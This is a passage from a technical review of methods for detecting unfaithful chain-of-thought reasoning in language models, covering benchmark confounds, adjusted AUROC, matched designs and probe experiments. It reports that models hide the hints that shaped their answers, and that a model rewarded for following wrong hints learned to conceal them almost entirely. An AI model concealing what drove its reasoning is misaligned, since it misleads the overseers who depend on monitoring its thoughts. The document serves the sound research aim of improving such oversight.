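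The audit tested one judge with one prompt, so its result may not apply to others. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested how well judges assess whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether the chain leaves out essential reasoning, and found that the judges' ranking depended on the task. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer. A keyword search classed 74.4% of the chains as faithful, a combination of keywords and LLM judges 82.6%, and a separate Claude Sonnet judge with a stricter standard 69.7%. For one model, the gap between classifiers was 30.6 percentage points. These differences show how much a judge's verdicts can depend on its standard, though they need not change how it ranks chains, which is all that AUROC measures.

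### What later detectors report

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a detector called CIE-Scorer. Some of the team also worked on FaithCoT-Bench. CIE-Scorer selects informative words in each sentence of the reasoning and traces which internal features of the model contributed to them. It builds one graph from these traces and another from the model's representations of the written sentences, then measures the distance between the two graphs. A large distance is supposed to mean that the written reasoning differs from the computation behind it.

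The evaluation of CIE-Scorer used Llama's answers in the four FaithCoT-Bench subjects and reported accuracy and F1 for each. It also compared post-hoc reasoning with spurious reasoning chains, but it did not separate correct answers from wrong ones or include a correctness baseline.

This omission matters more for CIE-Scorer than for an untrained method because CIE-Scorer learns from the benchmark's labels. Its training pushes the distance down for faithful chains and up for unfaithful ones. Chains with wrong answers are more often labelled unfaithful, so anything inside the model that marks a wrong answer would help the detector do this. Shen, Tan and colleagues trained the detector on one subject and tested it on others, and it transferred well between some subjects. This does not rule out that the detector relies on correctness, since that shortcut could transfer in the same way.

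The paper says that CIE-Scorer achieves the best results in all four subjects, but its comparison leaves out Faithful-Judge. The F1 scores of the one judge it includes are identical to those of Step-Judge in the benchmark paper. These are the F1 scores for Llama's answers, with Faithful-Judge's taken from the benchmark paper:

| Subject | Step-Judge | Faithful-Judge | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
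| LogiQA | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| AQuA | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Biomedicine | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

CIE-Scorer scores well below Faithful-Judge on LogiQA and only slightly above it in the other subjects. The comparison is not exact, because a trained detector has to be tested on chains outside its training data, which may differ from the ones Faithful-Judge scored.

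Angdembay and colleagues reviewed five 2026 studies that detect, measure or steer unfaithful reasoning, including the CIE-Scorer study, and said that none scored detectors against human labels separately for correct and incorrect answers. Scoring CIE-Scorer this way would require no new annotation, since the benchmark's release already records whether each answer is correct.

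## How is a stratified or matched evaluation carried out?

A stratified evaluation scores a detector separately on correct and on wrong answers. It needs four facts about each chain of thought: the detector's score, the faithfulness label, whether the answer is correct, and which question the chain answers. The FaithCoT-Bench release supplies the last three, so someone with a new detector only has to run it on the stored chains. A matched evaluation instead uses a test set in which faithful and unfaithful chains have the same mix of correct and wrong answers. Stratifying is still necessary when the test set is matched.

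### Checking which answers are correct

An error in the record of correctness can blur the two groups or swap them, as the mistaken README for FaithCoT-Bench would have done. The evaluator should therefore compare the models' stored answers with the answer key before computing anything else. Angdembay and colleagues got these counts for the release:

| Recorded in the data as | Answer matches the key | Answer differs from the key | No readable answer |
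|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, faithful | 679 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, unfaithful | 106 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, faithful | 1 | 200 | 80 |
| Wrong, unfaithful | 1 | 207 | 25 |

Only five chains contradict their codes. The same table is worth making for each subject, because a program that extracts answers can fail on just one format. In this release, the pattern held in all four subjects.

The 106 chains with no readable answer matter more. All but one are coded as wrong, and 80 of those 105 are labeled faithful (76%), compared with 201 of the other 409 wrong answers (49%). Leaving out all 106 raises the share of unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers from 45% to 51%, and the AUROC of the correctness baseline from 0.697 to 0.716. A detector with a pooled AUROC of 0.71 would therefore beat the baseline if these chains were included but not if they were left out.

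How to handle chains with no recorded answer depends on why it is missing. If the extraction program overlooked an answer in the text, a person can read the chain and record the answer. If the model never gave one, the chain doesn't belong in a test of faithfulness, because there is no answer that the reasoning could have produced. An evaluator who can't tell which happened should report the results with and without these chains.

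### Scoring each group

Next, the evaluator computes the correctness baseline on the same chains that the detector scored. The evaluator then computes one AUROC for chains with correct answers and another for chains with wrong answers, and reports how many faithful and unfaithful chains each group contains.

The evaluator has to fix the direction of the score beforehand, or at least choose one direction for both groups. If the evaluator instead reverses the score in any group where the result is below 0.5, no reported value will fall below 0.5, and a useless detector will look slightly informative. In a group of 26 unfaithful and 137 faithful chains, a useless detector would average about 0.55 with this practice.

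### Covariate-adjusted AUROC

Two AUROCs are awkward for ranking detectors. The covariate-adjusted AUROC combines them, weighting each group by its share of the unfaithful chains (a covariate is any other recorded property of the examples, here correctness):

adjusted AUROC = (unfaithful correct × AUROC among correct + unfaithful wrong × AUROC among wrong) ÷ all unfaithful

The within-group AUROC is the probability that a random unfaithful chain scores higher than a random faithful chain from the same group. One can compute it by finding, for each unfaithful chain, the share of faithful chains in its group that score lower, counting ties as half, and then averaging these shares.

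For the LLM judge on the full release, the calculation is

(107 × 0.830 + 233 × 0.679) ÷ 340 = 0.727

For the other signals, the weights are the numbers of correct answers (74) and wrong answers (147) with unfaithful reasoning among the 633 chains from the two open models. The last two columns are calculated from published figures and are approximate.

| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Groups weighted by pairs | Covariate-adjusted AUROC |
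|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, all 1,303 chains | 0.782 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Step-removal score, reversed | 0.651 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Correctness baseline | 0.696 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removing what correctness had added lowers the judge's score only from 0.78 to 0.76. The further fall to 0.73 comes from the weights. Chains with wrong answers make up 69% of the unfaithful chains but only 47% of the pairs within groups, so the adjusted figure gives more weight to the group in which the judge is weaker.

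The pooled and separate figures seem to use different labels, which matters most for the count of unsupported steps. If both groups use the yes-or-no label, the count's adjusted AUROC is about 0.54 rather than 0.57. Depending on the label, adjustment therefore removes either none of the count's small advantage over chance or more than a third of it. Anyone repeating the analysis should use one label throughout.

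### What the adjusted figure means

Janes and Pepe (2009) proposed the measure in medical statistics, for tests that detect disease, in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*. An earlier version, *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (2006), gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have more PSA, so some of the test's accuracy in the pooled result comes from age. The adjusted result compares men with and without the cancer who are the same age.

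Adjusting a medical test's AUROC for age is equivalent to using a different cut-off at each age, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is the same for everyone. Doctors can do this because they know the patient's age. An overseer who doesn't know whether an answer is correct can't choose a cut-off that depends on correctness, so the adjusted AUROC is a better measure of a detector's skill at judging reasoning than of how it would perform in use.

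Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, point out a further limit of the AUROC. It measures how well a test can tell which of two people is sick, and nobody in a clinic has to make that decision. They prefer the share of cases that a test detects at a fixed false-alarm rate. Using a long-running study of American physicians, Janes and Pepe estimated that PSA in stored blood identified 18% of the men who later developed prostate cancer if 2.5% of the other men at each age had a false alarm, and 27% if 5% did. The equivalent for a faithfulness detector would be the share of unfaithful chains it flags while flagging, say, 5% of the faithful chains in each group.

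When a test works better in some groups than in others, Janes and Pepe recommend estimating a separate ROC curve for each group and using the adjusted curve as a summary. The judge works better in one group than in the other, so its two separate AUROCs are more useful than the single value of 0.73.

### Choosing the weights

Research on model explanations already had a stratified measure with different weights. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) judged an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's output. The observer was a small language model trained for this task. But an explanation can help just by giving the output away. In one of their examples, the model is asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. It chooses "exhaustion", and the explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted.

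They therefore split the examples by leakage. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. For each example, the gain is 1 if the observer is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The measure is

½ × (average gain among leaking explanations + average gain among the others)

Equal weights stop the larger group from dominating the result, which mattered because, by the observer's estimate, about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset and about 97% in another leaked. Suppose 970 explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.1, and 30 don't, with an average gain of 0.4. The plain average is 0.11 and the adjusted measure is 0.25. But each of the 30 counts about 32 times as much as each of the 970, so a few odd examples among the 30 can move the result.

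With equal weights, the judge's AUROC would be about 0.75. It stays between 0.73 and 0.76 under all three weightings because neither group in FaithCoT-Bench is tiny, but the choice of weights could change which of two closely matched detectors scores higher. Weighting by share of unfaithful chains is the easiest to interpret, because the weights reflect the mix of unfaithful chains in the benchmark.

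### Testing differences by resampling questions

To learn whether a detector does worse on wrong answers, or whether it beats another detector, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference. The 1,303 labelled chains come from only 340 questions, and chains for the same question can carry less information than the same number of unrelated chains. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole questions:

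1. Draw 340 questions at random from the 340, allowing repeats, and take every labelled chain for each question drawn.
2. Compute each detector's AUROC among correct answers, its AUROC among wrong answers and its adjusted AUROC.
3. Record the differences of interest, such as correct minus wrong, or one detector minus another.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for each difference.

Drawing questions also preserves the link between the correct-answer and wrong-answer groups, since some models may answer a question correctly while others get it wrong. Drawing by question matters most when the test set has dozens of chains per question.

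Janes and colleagues follow the same rule in a study of newborn hearing, resampling babies because results from the same baby's ears are related. Their example also shows why both tests should be scored on the same resamples. After adjustment for age and sex, two hearing tests had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.601, each with a standard error of about 0.026. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.037. Scoring both tests on the same resampled babies reduced it to 0.021, because the tests tended to be right or wrong on the same babies. Comparing two separate intervals would miss this gain in precision. The interval for the difference still ran from −0.069 to 0.012, so the study did not establish which test was better.

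### Building a matched sample

The simplest form of matching, called frequency matching, keeps every unfaithful chain and draws an equal number of faithful ones at random from the same group. With the counts in the release, this gives 680 chains:

| | Unfaithful, all kept | Faithful, kept | Faithful, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 107 | 107 | 575 |
| Wrong answers | 233 | 233 | 48 |
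| Total | 340 | 340 | 623 |

The correctness baseline now flags 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains and 233 of the 340 faithful ones, or 68.5% of each. Its AUROC is

(1 + 0.685 − 0.685) ÷ 2 = 0.5

Matching discards 65% of the faithful chains, including 84% of those with correct answers. Because the draw is random, the evaluator should repeat the draw many times and report how much the results vary.

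Tracking correctness can no longer raise a detector's pooled AUROC on the matched sample, but it can still lower it, because about 43% of the pairs compare a correct answer with a wrong one. The hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes within either group, but scores every wrong answer below every correct one, rises from a pooled AUROC of 0.51 on the full release to only 0.78 on the matched sample, even though its adjusted AUROC is 1 on both.

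Janes and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a simulated test at two medical centres. The test is equally accurate at both, but healthy people at one centre get higher readings. When 36% of the people at one centre and 83% at the other have the disease, pooling the results overstates the test's accuracy. When half of the people at each centre have it, as they would after matching, pooling understates the accuracy. In *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* (2008), Janes and Pepe conclude that adjusting for the matched factor is still essential after matching. Pearce (2016) makes a similar point in epidemiology, listing the belief that matching by itself removes confounding as a common misconception in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*.

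Once the evaluator adjusts for answer correctness, there is little reason to discard chains. The adjusted AUROC has the same expected value in the matched sample as in the full release because, as Janes and Pepe note, choosing controls according to the covariate doesn't affect it. Only its precision changes. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* describes matching as efficient if the factor is a true confounder and only a moderate number of controls have to be discarded. Here matching discards 623 of 963 chains, which is more than a moderate number.

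Matching makes more sense before the expensive part of a study. In the physicians' study, the researchers knew who had developed cancer and had to pay for each blood test, so they tested 429 men with cancer and 1,287 without it, matched to within a year of age. Janes and Pepe found that, in many settings, matching is the most efficient way to use a covariate to choose whom to test. With faithfulness, the expensive part is usually the labeling, which has to come before matching because nobody knows which chains are faithful until experts have read them. Matching can still save money if the detector is expensive to run, as with perturbation tests that rerun the model for every step.

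### Pairs from the same question

Frequency matching balances correctness but not difficulty. It may compare an unfaithful chain on a hard logic puzzle with a faithful chain on an easy algebra problem, as long as both reach correct answers. A stricter design pairs an unfaithful chain with a faithful one on the same question, where both answers are correct or both are wrong, then counts how often the detector scores the unfaithful chain higher.

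Pairing faithful and unfaithful chains from the same question holds the question fixed, but it uses few of the chains. If three models answer a question correctly, one of them unfaithfully, and a fourth gets it wrong, the question yields two pairs and the chain with the wrong answer goes unused. A question with four faithful chains yields no pairs.

Pairing also does not remove differences between models. FaithCoT-Bench appears to have one chain per model for each question, so every same-question pair compares chains from two different models. If Qwen writes longer chains than Llama and is more often unfaithful, a detector based on length would score higher because of that difference. An evaluator could hold both the question and the model fixed by sampling the same model many times on each question, but the new chains would need labels.

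### Reweighting

An evaluator can give faithful chains unequal weights instead of discarding some of them. In the release, each faithful chain with a correct answer would get a weight of 107 ÷ 682 = 0.16, and each with a wrong answer 233 ÷ 281 = 0.83. The weighted totals are then 107 and 233, as in the matched sample, and the baseline's AUROC is again 0.5.

Weighting uses all the data and avoids the random draw, so the result is more stable than with a matched sample. But it has the same main weakness, because a pooled AUROC with these weights still compares chains with correct answers to chains with wrong ones. Weights are most useful for balancing several factors at once, such as correctness, subject and model, where separate groups would be too small to score. They become unreliable when some combination of factors has hardly any faithful chains, because those few get very large weights.

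### Regression with correctness as a covariate

A regression can estimate how the detector's score relates to the label once correctness is taken into account:

log-odds of unfaithful = a + b × score + c × wrong

where "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. If b is clearly above zero, the score carries information about faithfulness among answers that are equally correct. This form assumes that the score is equally informative in both groups, which is doubtful for the judge. Adding a term for score × wrong lets the two groups differ. Regression can also include length, subject and model without splitting the data into small groups, at the cost of assumptions about how each of them acts.

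An AUROC computed from the regression's predictions should not be reported as the detector's adjusted score. The predictions also use the answer key, so random numbers entered as the "detector" would still get about 0.70 on the release. Janes and Pepe give an example in which the disease raises a test's average by half a standard deviation and a covariate's average by one and a half, with a correlation of 0.1 between the two. These values give an AUROC of about 0.86 for the test and covariate combined, but an adjusted AUROC of about 0.60 for the test. In another example, both averages rise by one and a half standard deviations and the correlation is 0.9. The test alone then has an AUROC of about 0.86, but its adjusted AUROC is again only about 0.60, because most of what it detects is the covariate.

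A matched sample is a poor place to measure how much a detector adds to knowing whether the answer is correct. Matching reduces the baseline from correctness alone to 0.5, so the detector's contribution will look larger than it would in ordinary data. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, found that matched designs overstated the improvement from adding a medical marker to known risk factors by between two and ten times, understated the marker's performance by itself, and in some examples reversed the ranking of two markers.

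### How many examples are enough?

Splitting the data leaves fewer chains in each group. A widely used formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC of A, from u unfaithful and f faithful chains:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (u − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (f − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (u × f)

Q₁ is the probability that two random unfaithful chains both score higher than one random faithful chain, which the formula approximates as A ÷ (2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random unfaithful chain scores higher than two random faithful ones, which it approximates as 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

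The release has 26 unfaithful and 137 faithful chains among Llama's correct answers. If a detector's true AUROC on these chains is 0.65, then Q₁ is 0.481, Q₂ is 0.512 and the standard error is 0.062. A measured AUROC of 0.65 would therefore have a 95% interval of about ±0.12 (1.96 standard errors), from 0.53 to 0.77, which ranges from almost useless to fairly good. A detector this good would produce a result indistinguishable from chance about a third of the time.

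Angdembay and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a probe on these chains. Its AUROC was 0.76, but this was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.19) in a stricter test that accounted for their choice of the model's best layer. They describe the result as underpowered, meaning they had too few examples to detect a real effect reliably.

The same formula gives these intervals for other group sizes, again with a true AUROC of 0.65:

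| Unfaithful | Faithful | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 26 | ±0.15 |
| 26 | 137 | ±0.12 |
| 26 | 1,370 | ±0.12 |
| 52 | 137 | ±0.09 |
| 107 (correct answers, matched) | 107 | ±0.07 |
| 107 (correct answers, full release) | 682 | ±0.06 |
| 233 (wrong answers, matched) | 233 | ±0.05 |
| 233 (wrong answers, full release) | 281 | ±0.05 |

Ten times as many faithful chains would barely narrow the interval for Llama, because there are only 26 unfaithful ones. Matching reduces precision only slightly in the full release but more in small groups, where the interval widens from ±0.12 to ±0.15. The formula treats chains as independent, so real intervals can be wider when several chains answer the same question.

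The difference between a detector's AUROC on correct answers and its AUROC on wrong ones is harder to estimate than either AUROC. On the full release, the interval for this difference would be about ±0.08, so a real gap of 0.05 would usually go undetected. The shortage of labelled answers is worse for a single model. About one in six of Llama's correct answers has unfaithful reasoning, and at that rate, narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take nearly 1,000 labelled correct answers from Llama, but only 163 exist.

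## Can test sets be built in which correctness never differs?

FaithCoT-Bench has only 221 unfaithful chains from the two open models, and only 74 of them end in correct answers. Researchers can produce unfaithful reasoning on purpose instead of paying experts to label more, under conditions that make every chain end in the correct answer. The correctness baseline then scores exactly 0.5, and a detector cannot raise its score by identifying wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues built two test sets of this kind. The faithful and unfaithful chains in both sets still differ in other ways, and there is only limited evidence that the unfaithful reasoning in either set resembles what human annotators find.

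### Telling the model the answer

In instructed rationalisation, researchers give a model a mathematics problem from AQuA or GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) with one of two instructions. The first is to solve the problem step by step. The researchers keep these chains only if the answer is correct, and label them genuine. The second is to write clear, convincing reasoning that leads to the correct answer, which the researchers supply. They label these chains post-hoc. They then remove the instruction, so a detector receives only the problem and the written reasoning.

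Both classes use the same problems, so difficulty cannot separate them. But nobody knows how the model produced its steps under the second instruction. A model that can solve a problem may well work it out even after learning the answer, and its steps would then be as genuine as those in the other class. The request to be convincing may also change how the model writes, even if it doesn't change how it reasons.

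### Hinting at the answer after a mistake

The second construction, the hint-induced answer flip, does not ask the model to justify anything:

1. The model answers each problem without a hint. If it is correct, the chain counts as genuine.
2. If it is wrong, the researchers ask again and add that they think the answer is a particular option, but aren't sure. The option they name is the correct one.
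3. If the model now gives the correct answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the new chain counts as unfaithful.
4. The researchers remove the hint before testing a detector.

In the earlier AQuA example, Llama-3.1-8B made one of these flips, switching from E to the correct option, B, after a hint. Only the derivation of B enters the test set. It is compared with genuine chains from other problems, which Llama solved at the first attempt.

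The AQuA and GSM8K test sets yielded 185 flips and 428 genuine chains from Llama, and 70 flips and 464 genuine chains from Qwen2.5-7B. The main weakness is that all the flips come from problems the model got wrong at first. Those problems are probably harder on average, so a detector could score well by recognising hard problems.

Because the models choose their words partly at random, their answers can also differ by chance. Llama solved 59% of its flipped problems on one fresh attempt without the hint, so some of the "unfaithful" chains may be ordinary solutions in which the hint played no part. Angdembay and colleagues therefore claim only that the model's answer differed after the hint and that its reasoning did not mention the hint, not that they have shown the model started from the answer and worked backwards.

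To reduce the role of luck, they made a strict subset of flips from problems that the model also got wrong on two further attempts. This left 47 of Llama's 185 flips and 20 of Qwen's 70. If Llama had the same 59% chance of solving each of its flipped problems, it would have failed both attempts on about 17% of them, but it failed both on 25%. The problems therefore vary in difficulty, and the strict subset keeps the hardest. Its labels are cleaner, but it widens the gap in difficulty between the flips and the genuine chains.

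### How well probes separate the constructed classes

Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on both test sets. They fed each problem and its chain back into the model, recorded the activations in every layer at the end of the text, compressed them to 50 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression. For comparison, they trained classifiers that had access to less information. These are the AUROCs on held-out chains, except that the paper does not specify how it tested the text classifiers:

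| | Instructed, Llama | Instructed, Qwen | Flips, Llama | Flips, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on problem and reasoning | 0.739 | 0.809 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on problem alone | – | – | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Surface features of the text | 0.639 | 0.545 | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Text classifier | 0.502 | 0.564 | 0.611 | 0.751 |

The probe given only the problem separates flips from genuine chains better than chance, which confirms that the two classes contain different kinds of problem. The full probe beats the best simpler classifier by 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen, so much of its advantage over chance could come from the choice of problems or the wording.

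On the strict subset, the probes reached 0.818 for Llama and 0.837 for Qwen. The researchers see this as a sign of cleaner labels, but a wider gap in difficulty would also raise the scores.

The results do not depend on one phrasing of the hint. When the hint was a note saying that the answer key listed the correct option, the AUROCs were 0.731 and 0.824. On logic questions from LogiQA, they were 0.672 and 0.793, compared with 0.547 and 0.607 for surface features.

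The researchers tested instructed rationalisation in seven open models. Probes beat chance in all of them, with held-out AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81, and did worst on models trained to imitate the output of a stronger reasoning model. Surface features stayed near chance in every model except Llama and Gemma-4-12B.

### Probes on the human labels

Good results on a constructed test set are useful only if the chains in it resemble the unfaithful reasoning detectors need to find. Angdembay and colleagues first trained probes directly on the FaithCoT-Bench labels, separately for correct and wrong answers. They picked the layer with the highest AUROC, which makes even a useless probe look better than chance. To allow for this, they shuffled the labels many times and picked the best layer again after each shuffle. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles in which the best AUROC was at least as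 high as with the real labels.

| Answers | Llama: AUROC | Llama: p | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.709 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.616 | 0.32 |
| Correct | 0.759 | 0.19 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

The probe for Llama's wrong answers is the most interesting of these, because none of the signals based on perturbation, step support or structure did measurably better than chance on wrong answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.67 when the researchers chose the layer using only the training data. It was between 0.60 and 0.71 when they held out one subject at a time, so the probe probably does not just recognise the subject.

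The probe also seems to use different information from the LLM judge. On the same 144 wrong answers from Llama, their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The judge had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe 0.656, and averaging their standardised scores gave 0.699. The improvement over the judge alone was statistically significant, although the lower end of its interval was only 0.02.

The researchers suggest that unfaithful errors and rationalised correct answers may be different phenomena, because each was detectable in a different model. The evidence is thin, since Llama's result for correct answers rests on only 26 unfaithful chains and a larger sample could easily change the pattern. Probes trained on wrong answers also failed on correct ones, and vice versa, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57, but small samples could explain that too.

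A probe can also find information that the model does not use. The researchers tested for this by pushing Llama's activations in the direction that the unfaithful chains had in common. At the strongest setting, this changed 22% of 51 answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. Pushing the opposite way changed 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. They describe these results as weak causal evidence.

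### Transfer from constructed to human-labelled chains

The researchers then trained probes on each constructed set and tested them on the human-labelled chains. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all layers, which avoids choosing a single layer. The constructed chains here all come from mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-induced flips | Wrong answers | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.484 (p = 0.741) |
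| Hint-induced flips | Correct answers | 0.555 (p = 0.108) | 0.425 (p = 0.930) |
| Instructed rationalisation | Wrong answers | 0.431 (not significant) | – |
| Instructed rationalisation | Correct answers | 0.557 (p = 0.116) | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |

Detectors trained on instructed rationalisation did not transfer to either group. Those trained on hint-induced flips transferred to wrong answers in Llama, and this result remained significant after correction for the two planned main tests (p = 0.034). They did not transfer in Qwen, where there were only 70 flips to train on.

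With flips from LogiQA, the pattern reversed. Llama's probes no longer transferred, while Qwen's reached 0.553 on wrong answers (p = 0.046) and 0.599 on the 37 that came from LogiQA (p = 0.016). These tests were exploratory and not corrected for trying three target sets, so they justify repeating the experiment with more data but don't count as a second confirmation.

Difficulty does not seem to account for Llama's transfer. A probe trained on the problem alone scored 0.413 on the human-labelled wrong answers, and a text classifier trained on the flips scored 0.476. On the strict subset the transfer was almost as strong, at 0.596, but with 47 flips it was no longer significant (p = 0.078). However, the problem-only probe can detect only difficulty that is visible before the model starts reasoning. A model may become uncertain of its answer while writing the reasoning, and a probe at the end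 of the text could detect this uncertainty.

Oddly, the flips helped with wrong answers and not clearly with correct ones, even though they all end in correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both the flips and the human-labelled chains, the written reasoning did not produce the answer the model would have reached by itself. They say this is true of the flips by construction, but that is doubtful for many flips because Llama solved 59% of the problems on a fresh attempt, and for the human-labelled chains it is a guess.

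An AUROC of 0.616 means ranking about five pairs in eight correctly, and the AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.57 when the researchers prepared the activations differently. The result is some evidence that flips share a feature with human-labelled unfaithful errors, but not that a detector trained on flips would be good enough to use.

The evidence that instructed rationalisation fails is stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones. On Llama's correct answers, the two constructions did about equally well (0.557 and 0.555), and with 26 unfaithful chains, neither result was distinguishable from chance or from moderate success. A transfer test also assumes that the human labels are right. If annotators misjudged many chains, a construction could produce real post-hoc reasoning and still fail the test. Angdembay and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to check constructed data against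 human labels before relying on it, but a poor result would not show whether the data or the labels were at fault.

### Hints towards wrong answers

Most hint experiments have not been limited to cases in which the model answers correctly. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the general method. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers, and found that these features influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them.

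Anthropic used both correct and deliberately incorrect hints, so the rates at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 mentioned the hints combine the two. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, where models make more mistakes. In a separate experiment that rewarded Claude for following wrong hints, it learned to follow them more than 99% of the time and, in most settings, mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Because of this design, unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers coincided almost completely.

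Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, each pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. All 10,276 influenced answers were therefore wrong, apart from a few where the answer key contained an error. According to a Claude judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

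Because these rates compare wrong answers only with other wrong answers, correctness cannot distort them. A problem would arise if someone used the unacknowledged cases as unfaithful examples and the same models' unhinted answers as faithful ones. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, got 90.9% of the unhinted questions right. The correctness baseline would flag all of its unfaithful chains and 9.1% of its faithful ones, for an AUROC of

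(1 + 1 − 0.091) ÷ 2 = 0.95

It would be 0.84 for the least accurate model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which got 67.7% right. A detector could score very well on such a test set without evaluating any reasoning.

Whether a chain counts as unfaithful also depends heavily on the hint. Young found that models acknowledged 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own earlier answer and 79.4% of those presented as coming from a stolen answer key. R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints overall, nearly twice the 39% that Anthropic found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The choice of text matters too, since a keyword search found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user.

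The direction of the hint may matter even more. Young, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If the helpful hints led to correct answers, most answers with unmentioned hints would be correct, the reverse of the association in FaithCoT-Bench. Angdembay and colleagues likewise had to discard only three chains for mentioning their hints, all of which were helpful. Results on a test set built from one kind of hint may therefore be a poor guide to results on the other.

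### Hints towards every option

Mirtaheri and Belkin asked each question without a hint and then again with a hint towards each option in turn, whether right or wrong. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it had already chosen that option without the hint. They assigned these labels without using the answer key and did not report results separately for correct and wrong answers.

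Correctness can still be strongly related to the labels. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 four-option questions right without a hint, and follows half of the hints that disagree with its own answer.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 100 | 1,400 |
| Aligned | 800 | 200 |

If the model's own answer is correct, any hint that changes it makes it wrong. As a result, 93% of the motivated responses are wrong, compared with 20% of the aligned ones, and the correctness baseline has an AUROC of 0.87. For a model that gets half the questions right, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.67. The association between motivated responses and wrong answers would be weaker if models followed correct hints more readily than wrong ones.

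The probes in this study read the model's activations either before it started reasoning or after it finished. The later probes beat a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the whole chain of thought, and the earlier ones did about as well as the monitor. In a harder version of the task, which also included responses where the model resisted the hint, the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82.

The task is to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. An accurate model usually would have if the hint was wrong, so detecting that the hinted option is wrong is a legitimate way to do this task. But a monitor that solves the problem itself could get a good score without assessing the reasoning. The probes also read activations from a prompt that still contained the hint. At the end of the reasoning, a separate probe could identify the hinted option more than 86%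 of the time in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, often even when the model had rejected it.

In this design, the models always chose their most likely next word, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain a changed answer as it can with the flips. Since each question came with a hint towards every option, both the motivated and the aligned responses should include correct and wrong answers. Scoring correct and wrong responses separately would need only the answer key. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones and leave this to future work.

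### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

All of these experiments treat silence about an influential hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this, arguing that written reasoning is a compressed account of what happens inside a model, so it may leave out a cause and still describe the rest accurately. The title is a reply to Barez and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further verification. Reasoning that omits the hint is unfaithful if faithfulness requires disclosing every important cause, but it is faithful by the causal standard if the hint shaped the steps and the steps then produced the answer.

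*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used hints towards a random option that the model had not chosen, so most of the changed answers were probably wrong. At least 80% of the resulting chains did not mention the hint. Replacing those chains with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so at least some of the answers depended on the text of the chain.

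To measure how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning, they split it into two parts:

direct effect = P(hinted answer, given hint and original reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and new reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and original reasoning)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with no hint and the original reasoning. Adding only the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40. Replacing only the reasoning, with the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint, raises it from 0.10 to 0.60. The hint's direct effect is then 0.30, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.50.

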